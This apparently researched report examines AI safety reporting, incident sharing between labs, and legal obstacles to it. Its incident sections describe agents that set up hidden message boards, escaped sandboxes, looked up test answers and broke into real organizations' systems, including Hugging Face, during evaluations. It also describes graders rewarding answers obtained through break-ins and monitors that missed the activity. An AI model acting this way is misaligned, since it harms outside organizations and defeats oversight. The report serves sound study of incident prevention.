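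Quick checks can sometimes find real weaknesses. Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August report was misleading. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes. It found the section broadly faithful but called one part more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic agreed the criticism was fair but published the report without fully addressing it, citing a lack of time. The model had a conflict of interest, so its review can't replace an outside one, but a lab could run such a check on every report at little cost.

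A more basic obstacle to common safety reports, according to Cotra, is that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A standard template would make reports easier to compare and gaps easier to notice. It could also make weak evidence look as if it came from an established method, as a certificate for good management might.

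Labs could save more by changing what each report covers. METR (2026) found it much more promising to assess misalignment across a whole company at regular intervals than to assess one model at its public release. A company may use a model internally long before release, or never release it, and most of its monitoring and security applies to every model it runs. Anthropic announced four major models between June and November 2026, so one thorough assessment every six months could have replaced large parts of four separate ones. So far, Anthropic has produced its risk reports in addition to the work for each release.

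## Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities between AI developers

A lab can read another lab's warning in an afternoon, while finding the same flaw itself might take months. AI developers share some warnings privately, report some to governments and publish others. The public record shows that warnings spread between labs, but contains little information about how much money they save or how much they reduce risk.

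### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main private channel is the voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. By May 2026 it covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits the exchange to three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
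- threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make weapons, hack networks or act autonomously

The exchange is confidential, and members may use what they receive only for safety and security. For example, a lab could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own safeguards, but not to improve its products in other ways.

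Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve a harmless or dangerous purpose. The jailbreak collections are probably the easiest of these to reuse, because a lab can run them automatically against each new model.

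The Forum has not published how many warnings members exchanged, which companies sent them, or how often a warning led the recipient to fix something. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe any. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, had earlier called the details of the agreement's use "unclear", and the progress report clarified only some of them. The published information doesn't show whether the agreement saves its members a lot of work or very little.

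It also leaves out some important developers. The Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, but for now it covers a much smaller share of its industry than INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, does.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage, which falls mainly to the affected developer.

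The distinction matters for cost because companies would share fewer near misses if telling another lab about one automatically created a duty to file a government report. An authority can also collect reports that none of its staff are able to act on. The Forum therefore recommends narrow definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for analysis. Its members have an interest in narrow definitions because they would have to file the reports, but pilots' reports to NASA also depend on keeping reporting separate from punishment.

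### What developers must report to governments

The EU, California and New York have each written rules for incident reports:

| | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
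| California's SB 53 | Injury or death caused by stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an emergency authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Events similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

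The European reports require the most information. A company must describe the chain of events, the model's role, the harm, the root cause and the corrective actions. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that took six months to resolve would need a first report, about six updates and a final report. The company could reuse much of the content in reports to California and New York, but the deadlines differ, so it may have to notify one authority before it knows what another requires.

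The public sees little of this reporting, because European reports go only to the authorities and California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary every year, which could help other labs if it describes what caused the incidents as well as how many there were.

Many of the events that worry AI researchers also fall outside these definitions. Under SB 53, if an agent broke into another company and nobody was hurt, the developer might have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether that condition was met. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages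 to each other. The incident caused no obvious harm and fits none of the European Code's categories cleanly, yet it revealed a behavior that had already contributed to a serious break-in.

### What companies and databases publish

OpenAI has tried to fill this gap with voluntary disclosures. After outsiders reported the wiki incident before the company did, OpenAI published a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs no further investigation, or within 12 if it needs a minor one. Complex cases take longer. An employee who thinks the company has wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

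By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. A deadline for publishing incidents cannot shorten the time it takes to discover them.

Some of the cases contain a lesson another lab could use. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI system grading the model's work marked some of the resulting answers correct. Other labs could check whether their own graders reward answers obtained by breaking in, which would be more useful to them than knowing about the download.

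The 19 cases are a small selection. By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Some of these episodes may be trivial or repeat the same problem. Because OpenAI decides what to publish, nobody outside the company can use the 19 cases to estimate how often its agents misbehave.

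Public databases cover more companies in less depth. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. It has two entries for a single break-in by a Meta model into another company's systems. One, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), mentions changes to those systems, while the other, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), says no damage occurred. A tally of entries would count the break-in twice, and an engineer looking for a fix would still need the developer's own account.

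### The Hugging Face break-in

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May 2026, when OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. Two weeks later, an agent tricked the same service into contacting the internet on its behalf.

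An OpenAI team saw signs of both problems in late May. On June 27, a security tool flagged the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. The people who repaired it didn't understand what the message board meant, and by July 8 the agents had built another board.

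The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test, and some of them searched online for its solutions. Starting on July 11, they used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on July 20, about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs. In 1974, United's warning about a dangerous approach to an airport had failed to reach another airline, but here the early warnings failed to reach the right people even within OpenAI.

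OpenAI's investigation found several causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded them for tampering with their surroundings. OpenAI had also run the test without the monitoring and other safeguards it used elsewhere.

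OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident. Outsiders checked parts of the investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate report on the models' behavior.

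OpenAI told Hugging Face and the maker of Artifactory about the flaws its models had used, and began notifying the owners of other services the models had reached. It also strengthened its sandboxes and now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It described the cost as significant but gave no figure.

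### How the warning reached other labs

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. These six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

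Problems this rare are easy to miss in a spot check. If a lab reads a randomly chosen share s of its transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one of the six bad runs is:

1 - (1 - s)⁶

Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Reading 1% of them gives about a 6% chance of finding at least one incident, and reading 10% gives about 47%. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search all of them.

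OpenAI's warning gave Anthropic a problem to look for but didn't supply a fix, because the fault Anthropic found was different from OpenAI's. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for several labs, had accidentally left an internet connection open, while Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. In one test, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude failed to reach the simulated company and attacked the real one.

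Some technical lessons transferred from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened its sandboxes partly because OpenAI had reported that a model could break out of a sealed one. Anthropic was also able to simulate the attack because OpenAI had published a step-by-step description of what the agents did. In the simulations, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked simulated outside systems, while its production models did not misbehave to the same degree.

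Anthropic now asks its outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved, tell the model explicitly which systems it may touch, and monitor runs as they happen. These practices address both companies' problems. Anthropic doesn't say whether it took the check for impossible tasks from OpenAI, so the two labs may have come up with it independently.

Irregular's mistake had affected other customers too. On August 4, OpenAI reported that its models had also broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case the next day. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity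 testing* (2026). A shared supplier can spread a defect to several labs at once, but Irregular could also correct the fault once for all of them. It said it was writing a paper on safer testing.

OpenAI's public disclosure raised Anthropic's safety costs in the short run. Anthropic had to search its records, pause some tests and training, and build new controls. In return, it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The Forum's private channel may also have carried useful details, but neither company mentions it in its account.

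### Comparison with nuclear power and aviation

The arrangements that reduced accidents in nuclear power and aviation had five features that also matter here. AI developers have some of them, mostly in a weak form:

| Condition | AI developers in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Partial | Forum members share in confidence, but nothing like pilots' immunity from fines covers a lab that reports a mistake |
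| A body that analyzes causes | Partial | METR and Redwood Research studied one major incident, but no organization publicly does this across all labs |
| Ranking of fixes | Absent in public | Companies rate the severity of incidents, not the benefit and cost of each possible fix |
| Inspection by peers | Mostly absent | Outside groups test models, but labs don't regularly inspect each other's test environments |
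| A shared stake in reputation | Partial | One lab's incident draws attention to the others, but customers can also switch to a rival |

Without a ranking of the new controls, developers could spend money on some that add little, because several of them overlap. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents would attempt 100 break-ins without any controls. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts would stop 90 on its own, but if better instructions already prevent 99, it would stop only 0.9 more on average.

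The monitor may still be worth the money. Labs remove safeguards from these tests to learn the most a model can do, so instructions that restrain the model could spoil the measurement. The instructions might also fail with the next model. A body that ranked the fixes would need to compare their costs and how likely they are to fail together, and labs would have to give it more information than they have published.

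Anthropic's requirements for outside testers come closest to a common standard for test environments, but Anthropic sets them as a customer, not as a peer reviewer. A team of sandbox engineers from several labs, modeled on INPO's visiting teams, might have asked Irregular how it knew that its connection was closed. But the labs would have to let competitors see some of their systems. This is riskier for them than for nuclear utilities, which serve different regions.

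The labs' public statements suggest both shared interest and competition. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other labs to check their records. It also listed ways its own incidents differed, noting that Claude had used an open connection while OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw. That difference helps engineers find the right fix, and it also helps Anthropic look safer than OpenAI.

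### Liability and secrecy

A company that discloses an incident gives investigators and possible victims evidence to use against it. After OpenAI's July announcement, 15 state attorneys general asked for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the full report came out, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. A lab has more to lose by disclosing a break-in that nobody else has noticed.

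According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Willison (2026), Google learned in July of three cases in which its model had entered real companies' systems, but disclosed them only when the newspaper asked in September. Google explained that the model had caused no harm and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. On those facts, the cases might not have met a legal threshold for reporting. Other labs could still have learned from these near misses, including what made the model stop.

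Blanket immunity would encourage reports, but it could also leave victims without compensation and protect a careless company. Regulators could instead offer limited immunity, as pilots have, protecting a lab that quickly reported a near miss while keeping their powers over incidents that harmed someone. They would have to decide whether this protection covers an intrusion that damaged nothing.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary. OpenAI had to tell software makers about newly discovered flaws before publishing details that attackers could use, and Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organizations that Claude had entered. But a warning without technical detail is hard to act on. The Forum's confidential channel could let labs exchange details that would be dangerous to make public. Its limits on how labs use shared information are harder to enforce when the information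 concerns a model's abilities, because a researcher who learns how a rival's model gained a dangerous skill cannot forget it when working on other projects.

### Competition law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even some with a public purpose. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case centers on September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

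Labs take on more antitrust risk when they act jointly than when they only share information. The lawsuit isn't about sharing jailbreaks or incident reports, which need not affect what a company charges or when it releases a model, and the Forum says its procedures ensure compliance with antitrust law. A lab can tell its rivals that a test environment is unsafe, but if they all then agreed to stop training until someone fixed it, that agreement would be much closer to the conduct challenged in the lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work after the summer's incidents, but a joint pause would have carried more legal risk.

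Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Instead of granting an exemption, regulators could issue guidance on what competitors may discuss under existing law.

The case for antitrust guidance is strongest for incident sharing. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance for AI could reassure labs without allowing agreements that hurt customers in the name of safety. But agency guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing, and the September plaintiffs are private subscribers. A statutory waiver could give companies more protection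 if they wanted to agree on a pause. They probably don't need a waiver to exchange reports about flaws, since the Forum's members have been doing so without one since 2025.

### When reporting adds cost without learning

Reports can accumulate faster than anyone can learn from them. Anthropic had this problem internally in spring 2026. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments faster than staff could fix them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company had to freeze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuild its review process so that it could deal with the reports properly. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

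The same thing could happen to a regulator or an industry body that received tens of thousands of reports. The total cost of handling them is roughly:

C = N·r + G·a + K·m·L

*N* is the number of reports, and *r* is the time to read each one. *G* is the number of separate causes that analysts investigate, and *a* is the time each investigation takes. *K* is the number of new requirements. Each requirement takes *m* days of work per release for *L* releases.

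In an invented example, 10,000 reports take half an hour each to read, or 625 working days in total. Analysts trace them to 40 causes and spend 20 days on each, which adds 800 days. They find that ten new checks, each taking one day per release, would deal with most of the danger. The checks take 200 days over 20 releases, which brings the total for all the work to 1,625 days.

If the lab skipped the 800 days of analysis and instead added a check after every hundredth report, it would have 100 checks, which would take 2,000 days over the same 20 releases. Its total would rise to 2,625 days, and it might still miss the main causes. The example assumes analysts can group the reports correctly. If the incidents had nothing in common, investigating them would save much less.

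A requirement can also come to cover more work without anyone adding a new one. OpenAI's monitoring rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it will cover a growing share of the company's training and testing as its models improve. That may be right, since more capable models can do more damage, but costs will rise unless monitoring gets cheaper. OpenAI could review the threshold as it learns which activity causes problems, much as INPO stopped its special generator visits when performance improved.

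Temporary measures are easier to end when a company sets the conditions for ending them in advance. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer.
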